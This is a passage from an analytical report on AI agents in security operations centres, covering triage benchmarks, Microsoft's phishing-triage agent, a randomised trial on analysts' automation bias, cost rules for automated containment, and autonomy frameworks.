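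The researchers helped the agents with those searches by writing most of the available queries in advance and listing signs of attack to look for, including repeated failed logins, which this attack produced in large numbers. The test also repeated one attack 100 times, so it measured consistency rather than the ability to recognise different attacks. GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time, but it was so cautious that it also called the harmless case "uncertain" in all 100 runs. If uncertain alerts go to a person, that agent would have saved no work on harmless ones.

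Agents can also fail to understand evidence that someone has already found and organised. In *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) gave models reports on malicious programs and known attackers, then asked multiple-choice questions about them. The models correctly answered 23–34% of the questions about malicious programs and 43–53% of those about attackers. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, so guessing would have scored below 2%. The models did not have to decide whether to close or escalate an alert, and *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises the test for not making them extract evidence from raw records. Deason and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions are an imperfect substitute for real work.

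The table compares these tests by what the agent has to do. The percentages and scores measure different things, so they don't show which tests are harder.

| Test | What the agent receives | What it must do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval | A report on malware or attackers | Answer multiple-choice questions | 23–34% correct on malware, 43–53% on attackers |
| SIABench, triage | An alert and the related traffic | Decide whether the alert is real | GPT-5 missed 3 of 55 attacks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed 1 |
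| Anand and colleagues, triage | Logs from the relevant period | Recognise an attack | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught all 10, with many false alarms from Gemini |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | A vague alert and mostly prepared searches | Choose "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain" | Models recognised one attack in 81–100% of runs |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | An alert and a large database | Find a specific fact | Best score 0.606 out of 1 |
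| ALERT-BENCH | An alert and a searchable SIEM | Find evidence, then close or escalate | Five designs missed 40–70% of attack alerts and AIDA missed 3.1% |

Whoever supplies the evidence has already made several decisions for the agent, including which machine, period and type of log to examine. In the accountant's case, almost any analyst who saw the Brazilian login next to the new forwarding rule would suspect theft. An agent that sees only the login has to decide to check for forwarding rules, find the right log and write a search that works. If it fails at any of these steps, it may get an empty result that looks the same as the result for an account that hasn't been compromised.

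The task is harder still without an alert to start from. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Chona and colleagues asked agents to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints, and leading models failed badly.

### Would newer models miss fewer attacks?

Newer models would probably miss fewer attacks than GPT-4.1 did in the five older designs. In ExCyTIn-Bench, where agents also have to search for evidence, GPT-4.1 scored 0.338, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606. The newer models were much better at finding evidence, though the scores include partial credit and can't be converted into miss rates. Both newer models are from late 2025, and none of the tests in the table includes the leading models of late 2026. Miss rates of 40–70% therefore can't be assumed to be typical of current agents.

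A better model may also need less help from the agent's design. Jajodia and colleagues found that older models did much better when told to reason before each action, while GPT-5 did about as well without that instruction. A newer model might likewise search again after an empty result without being told to. But AIDA's investigator missed far fewer attacks than older designs using the same model, GPT-4.1, so at least some of their failures came from how the agents worked.

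An agent's miss rate can change with the model even when the design stays the same. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five openly available models on the 300-alert sample. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, missed four of the 54 attack alerts, the same number as GPT-4.1. Gemma4 31B missed none but raised 31 false alarms. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest of the five, missed 21, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49. A miss rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, instructions and search tools, and a SOC that changes its model would have to measure it again.

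## Can AI close alerts that no person will check?

Microsoft already sells an AI agent that closes reports of suspicious emails when it judges the emails harmless, and no analyst has to check them afterwards. How much this weakens security depends mainly on the agent's recall. If the agent misses one malicious email in five, which is roughly what Microsoft measured in 2025, analysts could find about half of the missed emails by reading everything the agent closed, but they would then be reading nearly the whole queue. If the agent misses one in a hundred, the same reading would find almost nothing.

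### Microsoft's triage agent

Many companies give employees a button for reporting suspected phishing (emails that try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware). In most organisations, more than 90% of the reported emails are harmless, according to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog. Microsoft's agent reads each reported email, inspects its links and attachments, and usually reaches a verdict within 15 minutes.

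According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent resolves an alert it judges to be a false alarm, but leaves the alert open for an analyst if it judges the email malicious. A separate Microsoft feature then looks for similar emails and proposes responses, which an analyst must approve. The AI therefore makes the final decision only when it considers an email harmless.

Analysts can still supervise those closures, but nothing in the process requires them to. The agent writes an explanation for every verdict, and analysts can filter the queue for incidents it has handled and change its classification. The agent's performance page shows its daily activity, its average time per alert and the computing capacity it has used, none of which would reveal a missed attack.

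Microsoft released the agent for general use with reported emails in November 2025. In March 2026 it added some cloud and identity alerts as a preview, an early version that customers can try. The documentation lists more than 50 kinds of cloud alert but only three kinds of identity alert. One of the three, for suspicious inbox rules, could cover the rule forwarding the accountant's invoices, but her login from Brazil isn't on the list. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Microsoft's announcements, shows no general release of the cloud or identity features between June and late November 2026.

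For some customers, the realistic alternative to the agent is a rule that closes alerts automatically, rather than careful human review. Microsoft's software has a built-in rule that resolves every alert about a reported email, and customers have to switch it off before the agent can work. A SOC that relied on this rule had already stopped asking its analysts to judge each report. Microsoft's *defender news* explains that such rules don't stop the company's other automated investigations, so the emails still get some examination.

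### A trial with planted mistakes

The best evidence on this kind of closure comes from Bono's randomised trial at Microsoft, which used 93 emails that employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent judged all 93 correctly, so the trial could not test whether analysts would notice an error by the agent.

Bono therefore planted some. Ten malicious emails received a false "harmless" verdict, with an explanation borrowed from a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, came with the explanation for a genuine one. Five harmless emails received a false "malicious" verdict in the same way. Each analyst then judged 25 emails:

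- four malicious emails with the correct verdict
- one harmless email that the agent supposedly called malicious
- 19 harmless emails with the correct verdict
- one malicious email that the agent supposedly called harmless

This mix gave the agent 80% precision and 80% recall. Bono chose these figures because they were close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples. The agent's perfect score on the original emails is consistent with them, since an agent that misses one malicious email in five would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

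Bono randomly divided the 167 analysts into three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and knew nothing about an AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the five flagged emails first and could read the agent's verdict and explanation for all 25. Bono told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were right. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, and didn't know an AI had sorted them.

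The analysts earned more for being fast and accurate, up to $85. A correct answer was worth four points on a malicious email and one point on a harmless one.

Bono wanted to evaluate the paper's "resolve-benign" protocol, in which analysts read only the flagged emails and the agent closes the rest. But the aware group judged every email. Bono calculated the protocol's results afterwards by combining the analysts' verdicts on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others.

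| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | Malicious emails found per minute, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 42% | 79% | 1 |
| Resolve-benign, agent makes no mistakes | 100% | 88% | 6.5 times |
| Resolve-benign, agent has 80% precision and recall | 88% | 70% | 5.0 times |

The gains per minute in the table are based on about 12% of reported emails being malicious, as in the original 93. In Bono's pessimistic case, the agent has 80% precision and 80% recall, and 20% of the emails are malicious. Analysts with the agent then find 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it.

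### What the 6.5-fold gain measures

Most of the gain comes from reading fewer emails. If 12% of emails are malicious, an analyst working alone reads more than eight emails for every malicious one, while a perfect agent would forward only the malicious ones. Bono used the blind group to separate this effect from the benefit of seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. The shorter queue accounted for 83% of the gain, and seeing the verdicts and explanations accounted for 17%.

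Microsoft has turned this result into a different claim in its marketing. *Security Copilot for SOC* (cristinadagamah, 2025) announced that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts", without mentioning time. Microsoft (2026) repeated the claim when it extended the agent to cloud and identity alerts, adding that the comparison was with analysts working alone. But analysts working alone found 79% of the malicious emails in the trial, so a perfect system would have found only 1.27 times as many.

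The effect on recall is much less certain than the effect on speed. With an agent that made no mistakes, recall rose from 79% to 88%. Analysts rejected the other 12% of malicious emails even though the agent had correctly flagged them. With an agent that was 80% accurate, recall fell to 70%. After adjusting for differences in the analysts' experience, Bono estimated the fall at four percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that the agent raised productivity without reducing protection.

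The data don't support such a firm conclusion. Judging from the published estimate and its p-value, they are compatible with a fall in recall of about 15 points or a small rise. Bono had suggested a difference of up to three points as an example of an acceptable margin, and this trial was too small to show that recall stayed within it.

### Why analysts missed attacks labelled harmless

The trial also measured automation bias by comparing the aware group with the control group, which judged the same kinds of email without seeing a verdict.

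| Type of email | Result measured | Verdict visible | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent says malicious | Correctly judged malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent says malicious | Wrongly judged malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, agent says harmless | Correctly judged harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, agent says harmless | Wrongly judged harmless | 46% | 17% |

A false "harmless" verdict raised the share of analysts who missed the attack from 17% (9 of 52) to 46% (26 of 56). Each analyst saw only one attack email. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

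Bono found no similar effect for malicious verdicts and concluded that analysts were not "rubber-stamping" them. Analysts who saw the verdicts also spent about 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. This is encouraging, but the six-point difference for harmless emails labelled malicious has a margin of error of about 19 points, so Bono could easily have missed a moderate tendency to accept false malicious verdicts. The analysts who saw the verdicts also saw the flagged emails first, when the task was still unfamiliar, which may explain some of the extra time.

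The field study by Banstola and colleagues fits the same pattern, since the analysts overruled some malicious verdicts but no benign ones. The researchers considered only one case a clear error by the agent. A computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a visitor's internet address, and the alert included, as background, a link about malware that uses the same service. The agent reported the malware as if it had been found on the computer, although nothing connected the two, and the analyst rejected the verdict.

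People may check alerts judged malicious more carefully than those judged harmless, because a harmless verdict lets the analyst move on while a malicious one creates work. Someone then has to remove the emails, reset a password or explain the incident to a customer, and people will question a weak case.

Relying on "harmless" verdicts was also a sensible strategy in the trial. An analyst who accepted one without reading the email would expect 0.95 points, because 95% of these verdicts were right. Calling the email malicious without reading it would earn only 0.2 points on average, even though catching a real attack earned four. Still, the analysts didn't skip these emails. They spent only about a quarter less time on harmless emails than the control group, and that difference could be due to chance.

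The verdicts seem to have changed the analysts' readiness to call an email harmless more than their ability to recognise a malicious one. Signal detection theory separates these two things. Its usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For emails that the agent called harmless, the control group caught 83% of the malicious ones but also wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 1.34. The aware group caught 54% and wrongly flagged 14%, which gives 1.18. These are rough calculations from group averages, but they suggest that much of the rise in missed attacks was the price of fewer false alarms.

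The order of the emails may have contributed too, because people tend to miss more malicious emails when they are rare. After the first five emails, only one of the aware group's next 20 was malicious, while a fifth of the control group's emails were malicious throughout. The blind group saw the same order as the aware group without the verdicts, so its results could help settle this, but Bono doesn't report how often it missed the malicious emails.

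### Is it worth reviewing what the agent closes?

Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent calls harmless has little benefit, because analysts will probably agree with the agent. Yet the aware group disagreed with 54% of the wrong closures. Whether finding wrong closures is worth the effort depends on how many there are.

Let *r* be the agent's recall, *c* the share of its correct malicious verdicts that analysts confirm, and *d* the share of its missed attacks that analysts would find among the closed emails. The recall of the whole arrangement is then

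combined recall = r × c + (1 − r) × d

With the trial's figures and no review of closures, combined recall is 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%. If analysts read the closed emails with the verdict visible, *d* is 0.54. The review then adds 0.20 × 0.54, or about 11 percentage points, and combined recall rises to 81%. The same review adds 2.7 points if the agent has 95% recall and about half a point if it has 99%, because there are fewer missed attacks to find.

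In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 reported emails, 120 of them malicious, an agent with 80% precision and recall would flag 120 emails, 96 of them malicious, and close the other 880, including 24 malicious ones. The table applies the trial's error rates and reading times to five ways of dividing the work. Bono labels the reading times as seconds, but they match the totals for 25 emails only if they are minutes, so the calculation uses about two minutes per email.

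| Arrangement | Emails people read | Hours of reading | Malicious emails found, out of 120 | Harmless emails judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review of closed emails | 120 | 5 | 84 (70%) | 13 |
| Random review of 10% of closed emails, verdict hidden | 208 | 9 | 86 (72%) | 43 |
| Review of all closed emails, verdict visible | 1,000 | 32 | 97 (81%) | 133 |
| Review of all closed emails, verdict hidden | 1,000 | 40 | 104 (87%) | 313 |
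| People alone | 1,000 | 39 | 99 (82%) | 311 |

Bono reports 79% recall for people alone, slightly lower than the table's 82%, which comes from the error rates for each type of email.

Reading every closed email with the verdict visible takes 27 extra hours and finds 13 more malicious emails, or about one every two hours. Some SOCs would spend that time, since one stolen password can lead to a serious break-in. But the estimate depends heavily on how long each email takes to read. According to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025), Microsoft says that analysts can need up to 30 minutes to confirm that a reported email is harmless. If every closed email took that long, finding each additional malicious one would take about 34 hours.

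When analysts review every alert and can see the agent's verdict, they find about as many attacks as they do without the agent, but raise fewer than half as many false alarms. So the agent can be useful even to a SOC that doesn't let it close any alerts, although the SOC loses most of the time it would have saved.

If reviewers performed like the control group, hiding the verdict would help them catch more of the agent's mistakes, but they would also raise many more false alarms. The verdict is also hard to hide, because a reviewer who knows that a pile contains only closed emails already knows the agent's verdict. The SOC would have to mix in emails that the agent had flagged. Even then, malicious emails would be rarer than in the trial, so reviewers might miss more than 17% of them.

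A random review finds few attacks directly. In the example, two or three of the 88 sampled emails are malicious. The review is mainly useful for estimating how many attacks the agent misses, which the SOC can't learn from its dashboard, but a reliable estimate may need a much larger sample.

The calculation also shows that having a person check the agent's decisions does not always make them safer. The agent correctly flags 96 malicious emails, but analysts reject about 12 of those flags. They also correctly reject 11 of the 24 flags it raises on harmless emails. Analysts thus miss almost as many attacks among the flagged emails as they would catch by reviewing every email the agent closed. The trial may exaggerate this problem, because analysts had only a folder of files and couldn't ask the recipient or a colleague about an email.

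Bono's recommendation is therefore reasonable for a very accurate agent and much weaker for an agent with 80% recall. Bono expected the agent to improve after the trial, and newer language models may well have raised its recall. But a customer can't assume a particular figure, and the metrics Microsoft describes for the agent's performance page don't include recall.

### Other experiments on relying on AI

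Nobody appears to have repeated Bono's trial with a different product or a different type of alert. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but the researchers lacked the resources and ethical approval to run it. Thurner and colleagues call for a trial that would compare senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without a language model, and vary whether the model shows its reasoning, sources or confidence.

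The closest published experiment used people who were not security analysts. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people sort emails and 24 people with a background in computer science examine network traffic. Participants worked without help either first or last, and with a language model the rest of the time. They did better with the model on both tasks, but they tended to accept its confident answers, right or wrong.

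The improvement differed by task, with people sorting emails raising fewer false alarms and people examining network traffic missing fewer attacks. The models' instructions may partly explain this. The researchers told the traffic assistant to treat every event as malicious unless there was convincing evidence otherwise, and told the email assistant to be cautious and objective. If people follow a confident assistant, the kind of mistakes they make will depend on whether it is biased towards "malicious" or "harmless", and an agent built to clear a queue may be biased towards "harmless".

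The experiment was small. Each person judged only three emails or two traffic samples with the model's help. Everyone in the traffic group worked alone first, so practice could account for part of the improvement. The email task used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and the traffic task used GPT-4.

Findings outside security differ on how strongly automation bias affects experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did work that resembled their own jobs, which included all four that found no bias. But in Bono's study, professional analysts doing a familiar task were strongly affected. Being paid partly for speed may have made them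 less careful than they would be at work.

Training may help people resist wrong advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task, looking at easy cases in which the AI gave wrong advice. The academy group's odds of following that advice were about 60% lower, after adjustments for factors such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. The academy also selects its students, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

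Another possible safeguard is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases, but in 38 cases, about 7% of all assessments, it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The 7% can't be compared directly with Bono's 46%, which covers only emails the AI got wrong. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

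A SOC that used this method on every alert would lose most of the time the AI saves, because an analyst would have to examine each alert before seeing what the AI had found. The method would make more sense for a sample of closed alerts.

The effort needed to disagree with an AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. With Microsoft's agent, a closure stands unless someone finds the alert, chooses a new classification and enters a reason.

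### From reported emails to other alerts

Reported emails are unusually well suited to automatic closure because most of the evidence is in the message itself or can be found by following its links and opening its attachments in a protected environment. For many other alerts, an agent has to search logs for the evidence, and agents have sometimes closed alerts about real attacks because their searches found nothing. Analysts reviewing such a closure would also lack the evidence if they saw only the records the agent had retrieved.

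Malicious emails are also common among reported emails because an employee has already found each message suspicious. About one in eight was malicious in Bono's original set, compared with about one alert in 10,000 at the supercomputing center. With an 80% agent and the verdict visible, analysts in the email example read 68 closed emails for each additional attack they find. At one attack per 10,000 alerts and the same error rates, they would read about 93,000. In the imaginary SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, they would have to read every closed alert for more than nine days to find one missed attack, and they would probably become less attentive long before then.

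The low base rate of attacks makes it impractical for people to review every alert, but it doesn't make closing an alert without review any safer. The agent therefore needs higher recall on alerts where missed attacks are rare and hard to find afterwards.

The consequences of wrongly closing an alert also differ. An employee who reports a phishing email already suspects it and may not have clicked on anything. A wrong closure can still leave copies in colleagues' mailboxes, because the search for similar emails relies on the agent's verdict. An alert about a stolen account may be the only warning that an intruder is already inside, and closing it gives the intruder more time.

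Microsoft's other published figures on automated triage measure how much work is automated, not how many attacks are missed. The company reports that agents in its own live environments automate 75% of phishing and malware investigations under expert supervision. Its managed security service says that AI lets it automatically triage half of the "noise" with high precision.

The trial therefore gives little direct support for closing cloud and identity alerts. Some cloud alerts on Microsoft's list, such as one for a command run with high privileges, can result from either an attack or an administrator's normal work. The alert about a suspicious inbox rule is also ambiguous. If the accountant's mailbox starts forwarding invoices, the agent has to establish whether she created the rule for an outside bookkeeper or an intruder created it to steal from the company. Analysts can teach the agent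 such local facts about reported emails, but Microsoft doesn't yet offer that option for cloud and identity alerts.

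## Where should AI act alone, and where should a person decide?

AI should act alone where a wrong action would do much less harm than waiting for a person. A person should decide where a wrong action could do serious damage, or where nobody has checked how reliable the AI's estimates are. By this standard, isolating a laptop is often better suited to automation than closing an alert, although closing an alert seems milder.

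### A cost rule for acting and closing

Suppose a system estimates that an alert has probability *p* of coming from a real attack. It can isolate the affected computer now or wait for a person. Let *D* be the damage from isolating a computer that was not under attack, and let *L* be the loss avoided by isolating a computer that was under attack at once instead of after the wait. On average, acting at once saves *p* × *L* and costs (1 − *p*) × *D*, so it pays when

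p × L > (1 − p) × D

which is the same as

p > D ÷ (D + L)

The table applies this rule to four actions. All the amounts are illustrative.

| Action | Damage if wrong (D) | Loss avoided if right (L) | Act at once if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop at night | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Isolate a laptop when an analyst could respond in minutes | $500 | $2,000 | 20% |
| Disconnect a payment server | $200,000 | $500,000 | 29% |
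| Block only some of the server's traffic | $20,000 | $400,000 | 5% |

At the 1% threshold, a company breaks even if it isolates 100 harmless laptops for each one under attack, because 100 mistakes at $500 cost as much as one delay at $50,000. The threshold for the same laptop is much higher when an analyst is available, because *L* is only the loss caused by the delay, not the full cost of the attack. A company could therefore reasonably let AI isolate laptops at night and require approval during the day. The last row shows that automating a narrower action can be justified on weaker evidence, even if the action stops less of the attack.

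Closing an alert needs a different comparison. A review costs the same whether or not the alert is real, while closing a real alert without review incurs the cost of the missed attack. If a review costs $30 and a missed attack costs $300,000, closing without review saves money on average only when *p*, the probability that the alert is real, is below 30 ÷ 300,000, or 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the reviewer would always recognise an attack. If the reviewer recognised only half of attacks, a review would be worth half as much, and the threshold would rise to 1 in 5,000.

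At the supercomputing center, about 1 in 10,000 alerts came from successful attacks. In a SOC with a similar rate, the average alert is at the threshold for closing, so an AI needs some evidence that an alert is safer than average before closing it. With these figures, an alert about a laptop at night should go to a person if the probability that it came from a successful attack is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

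A triage system can be inadequate even when the rule shows that reviewing its closures isn't worth the cost. In the imaginary SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, one of them a real attack, a system that misses half of all attacks still closes only about one real attack per 20,000 closures, so reviewing them all would cost more than it saved. Yet the system would miss about 180 attacks a year, and at $300,000 each they would cost about $55 million. A system that finds 99% of attacks would miss about four a year, at a cost of about $1.1 million, so switching to it would prevent about $54 million in annual losses.

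### Probabilities and costs that nobody knows

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. A system is calibrated if about 1% of the alerts it rates as 1% likely to be attacks turn out to be attacks, about 20% of those it rates as 20% likely do, and so on. Many models' raw scores aren't calibrated, but engineers can often correct them by comparing past scores with what the alerts turned out to be.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* applies the same kind of threshold to the choice between closing and escalating an alert. Its researchers weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. In simulations of analysts' decisions using two conventional classifiers, escalating alerts with a calibrated probability above that threshold cut the weighted total of errors by orders of magnitude compared with trusting uncalibrated scores.

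This result is weak evidence about calibration, because the simulated analysts who trusted the raw scores escalated alerts only above 70%. Lowering that threshold to 9.1% would have prevented many misses even without calibration. The simulation also included a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, but it had no effect at these costs, because those alerts were already above the 9.1% threshold.

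Language models can attach a confidence figure to a verdict, but the figure may not match how often they are right. AIDA's investigator, for example, gave 95% confidence to its verdict that an email program's routine logins were an attack. A SOC can check such figures for alerts it escalates, because analysts find out what happened. It seldom learns what caused the alerts it closes, and confirming a probability as low as 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of careful reviews.

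The costs are also uncertain. Isolating an ordinary employee's laptop might cost $500, but isolating one that an executive needs to approve a large order could cost far more, and the SOC may not know about the order. The loss avoided depends on what the intruder was about to do. If that loss were $5,000 instead of $50,000, the threshold for isolating the ordinary laptop would rise from 1% to 9%. This hardly matters when the probability of an intrusion is 60%, but it could change the decision for a weaker alert.

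Finally, the rule treats every action as separate, although a single faulty detection can affect thousands of machines. Isolating 5,000 laptops at once could cost much more than 5,000 times $500, because the help desk couldn't release them quickly and whole departments would stop working. Limiting the number of automatic actions per hour would contain such a failure, but it would also slow the response to a real attack that was spreading.

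### Learning to defer

A simple confidence threshold sends people the alerts that the AI is unsure about, even if people are no better at judging them. *Learning to defer* is a way of training a system to choose which cases to pass to a person. According to *AI, Meet Human* (2024), the aim is to call on people for cases that they are likely to get right and the machine is likely to get wrong. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

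total loss = the machine's loss on cases it keeps + the person's loss on cases it passes on

Passing the alert about the accountant's login from Brazil to an analyst helps only if the analyst can find out something the AI can't, such as whether the accountant is on holiday. An analyst at an outside firm who can't see the accountant's calendar and has nobody to call at 2:10 in the morning may do no better than the AI.

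People also have limited time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses this in fraud detection, where one model flags suspicious cases and a second system allocates them. The researchers tested six scenarios that varied the number of flagged cases and the relative cost of errors, since both affect which cases an expert should review.

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to security alerts. Earlier versions stopped adjusting which cases to defer once training ended, but the paper's system, L2DHF (learning to defer with human feedback), keeps adjusting as analysts respond.

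Four classifiers first give each alert a priority, from "critical" down to "normal". If an analyst has already judged an identical alert, the system reuses that judgement. For every other alert, a program trained by trial and error either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers to an analyst. It gains 9 points for deferring a critical alert that the classifiers had misjudged, and fewer points for less serious alerts. It loses 5 points for deferring an alert that the classifiers had judged correctly, and gets nothing for accepting their priority.

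These points imply a rule of the same form as before. If each alert is considered separately, deferring a possibly critical one is worthwhile only if the chance that the classifiers misjudged it exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + 9), or 36%. That is a high threshold for an alert that could reveal a serious attack. A SOC could change the points, and Jalalvand and colleagues did not try to find the best values.

The simulation covered 12 weeks of work, with about 400 alerts an hour, and used two public collections of network traffic. One simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for alerts, needed 4.5 minutes for a critical alert, and never made a mistake. The comparison systems included the classifiers alone and a fixed rule that deferred an alert when fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

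| | UNSW-NB15 collection | CICIDS2017 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Critical alerts ranked correctly by the classifiers alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| With the fixed rule | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| With L2DHF | 97.7% | 100% |
| Share of critical alerts that L2DHF processed | 99.7% | 63% |

On the first collection, the improvement was substantial, and the number of alerts deferred to the analyst fell from 16 an hour to 10 as the system learned. On the second, it stayed at 13.

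The perfect score on the second collection is probably misleading. It covers only the 348 critical alerts that L2DHF processed, not the other 205. L2DHF processes alerts in the order of priority that the classifiers assigned, so attacks they had labelled "normal" would come last. It reached 63% of the critical alerts, almost exactly the share that the classifiers had ranked correctly. L2DHF may therefore have confirmed the attacks that the classifiers had recognised and never reached most of those they had missed.

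Learning to defer works best when the AI is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. If the AI is confident that an attack is harmless, the attack won't reach a person unless the SOC also reviews some confident verdicts. Any system that uses an AI's own ranking to decide what people see has this weakness. Real analysts also make mistakes, and L2DHF would store and reuse those mistakes.

### Five levels of autonomy

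A SOC can set the AI's authority by type of task instead of alert by alert. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of authority, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Nothing | Handle every alert and response |
| 1, assisted | Ranks alerts and suggests actions | Make every decision |
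| 2, semi-autonomous | Prepares responses | Approve critical actions before they happen |
| 3, conditionally autonomous | Carries out defined responses, such as removing phishing emails | Supervise, and step in when a case is unusual |
| 4, fully autonomous | Handles detection, containment and recovery | Set policy and audit the results |

The most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. Level 2 requires a person to approve critical actions, often called "human in the loop", while level 3 lets them go ahead unless a supervisor intervenes, often called "human on the loop". Mohsin and colleagues use these terms inconsistently, labelling level 3 "human-in-the-loop" but elsewhere grouping levels 2 and 3 together as "on-the-loop". A SOC that adopts the scale should therefore write down which actions need approval instead of relying on the labels.

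One product can also operate at different levels of autonomy. Microsoft's phishing agent closes reports of harmless emails without approval, but an analyst must approve the removal of malicious ones.

Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for autonomy, *A*, in which every quantity runs from 0 to 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

*C* is the task's complexity, *R* its risk, *T* the analysts' trust in the AI, and the two λs are weights. More trust allows more autonomy, while risk and complexity reduce it. But when trust is complete, the formula gives the AI full autonomy, however risky the task. An AI that had earned complete trust could disconnect a payment server as freely as a laptop. The cost rule avoids this because it counts the damage from a wrong action even when the AI is very reliable. *T* also rises when an AI explains itself well, although a persuasive explanation can accompany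 a wrong answer.

The evidence for the scheme comes from exercises on a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. In each exercise, four people attacked systems such as the port's depth sensors, conveyor belt and autonomous train, while ten defended them. The defenders worked with CyberAlly, an assistant built on an OpenAI model. CyberAlly operated mostly at level 2 and gained more freedom as the defenders came to trust it.

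Mohsin and colleagues report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigations from three hours to one, and the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. They describe no control group, so practice or easier attacks could account for some of the improvement. They don't report the rate of missed attacks or compare the same task at different levels of autonomy. The exercises suggest that an assistant can speed up defenders, but they don't show which level of autonomy is right for which task. Analysts also had to reverse some unintended blocks by CyberAlly, although the paper gives no count.

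### Automatic containment in use

Some companies already let software contain attacks without human approval. In October 2023, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* reported that Microsoft's security software could automatically cut off a compromised computer, and that the feature was on by default.

Microsoft explains that the system, called automatic attack disruption, combines signals from computers, accounts, email and other software into one incident. It then identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls and contains them, which can mean disabling an account or blocking a computer's communications. It uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models. An unusual login would not be enough for it to act against the accountant's account. It would need stronger evidence, such as signs that someone was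 using the account for fraud.

In May 2026, Microsoft released a preview of a stronger way to isolate a suspect computer. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), a blog analysis, the older action makes other computers block connections with the suspect machine. The new one makes the suspect machine cut all its own connections except the one to Microsoft's security service, so it also works on a laptop in a café.

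The limits on the new action make sense under the cost rule. The action isolates only employees' workstations, and the isolation ends automatically after a set time. It excludes servers, where a mistake could do much more damage. For important servers, such as those that manage logins, an existing feature blocks only particular kinds of traffic and leaves essential functions running. According to IT-Administrator's *Preview* (2026), customers can also exempt a device from automatic isolation or choose programs and network destinations that stay available while it is isolated. Analysts can end the isolation early.

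Microsoft says it keeps its confidence in containment actions at 99% or higher. It defines confidence as precision, so about 99 in 100 actions should involve a real attack. Before releasing new detectors, it tests them without letting them act, and its experts keep reviewing the results.

That is far stricter than the 1% or 20% in the laptop example. If the evidence suggested a 50% chance of an attack, isolating the laptop at night would be worth about $25,000 on average, yet a system that required near certainty would wait. Microsoft has good reasons to be strict. It can't know what a mistake would cost each customer, and repeated mistakes would lead customers to switch the feature off, as Target did with automatic deletion before its 2013 break-in.

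The 99% figure is an average, so some actions may be less certain. If 98 out of 100 actions were certain and two were no better than a coin toss, the average would still be 99%. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the system doesn't act on. trackr.live noted that, as of May 2026, Microsoft had not published a false-positive rate for the feature across its customers or figures on how much time it saves them.

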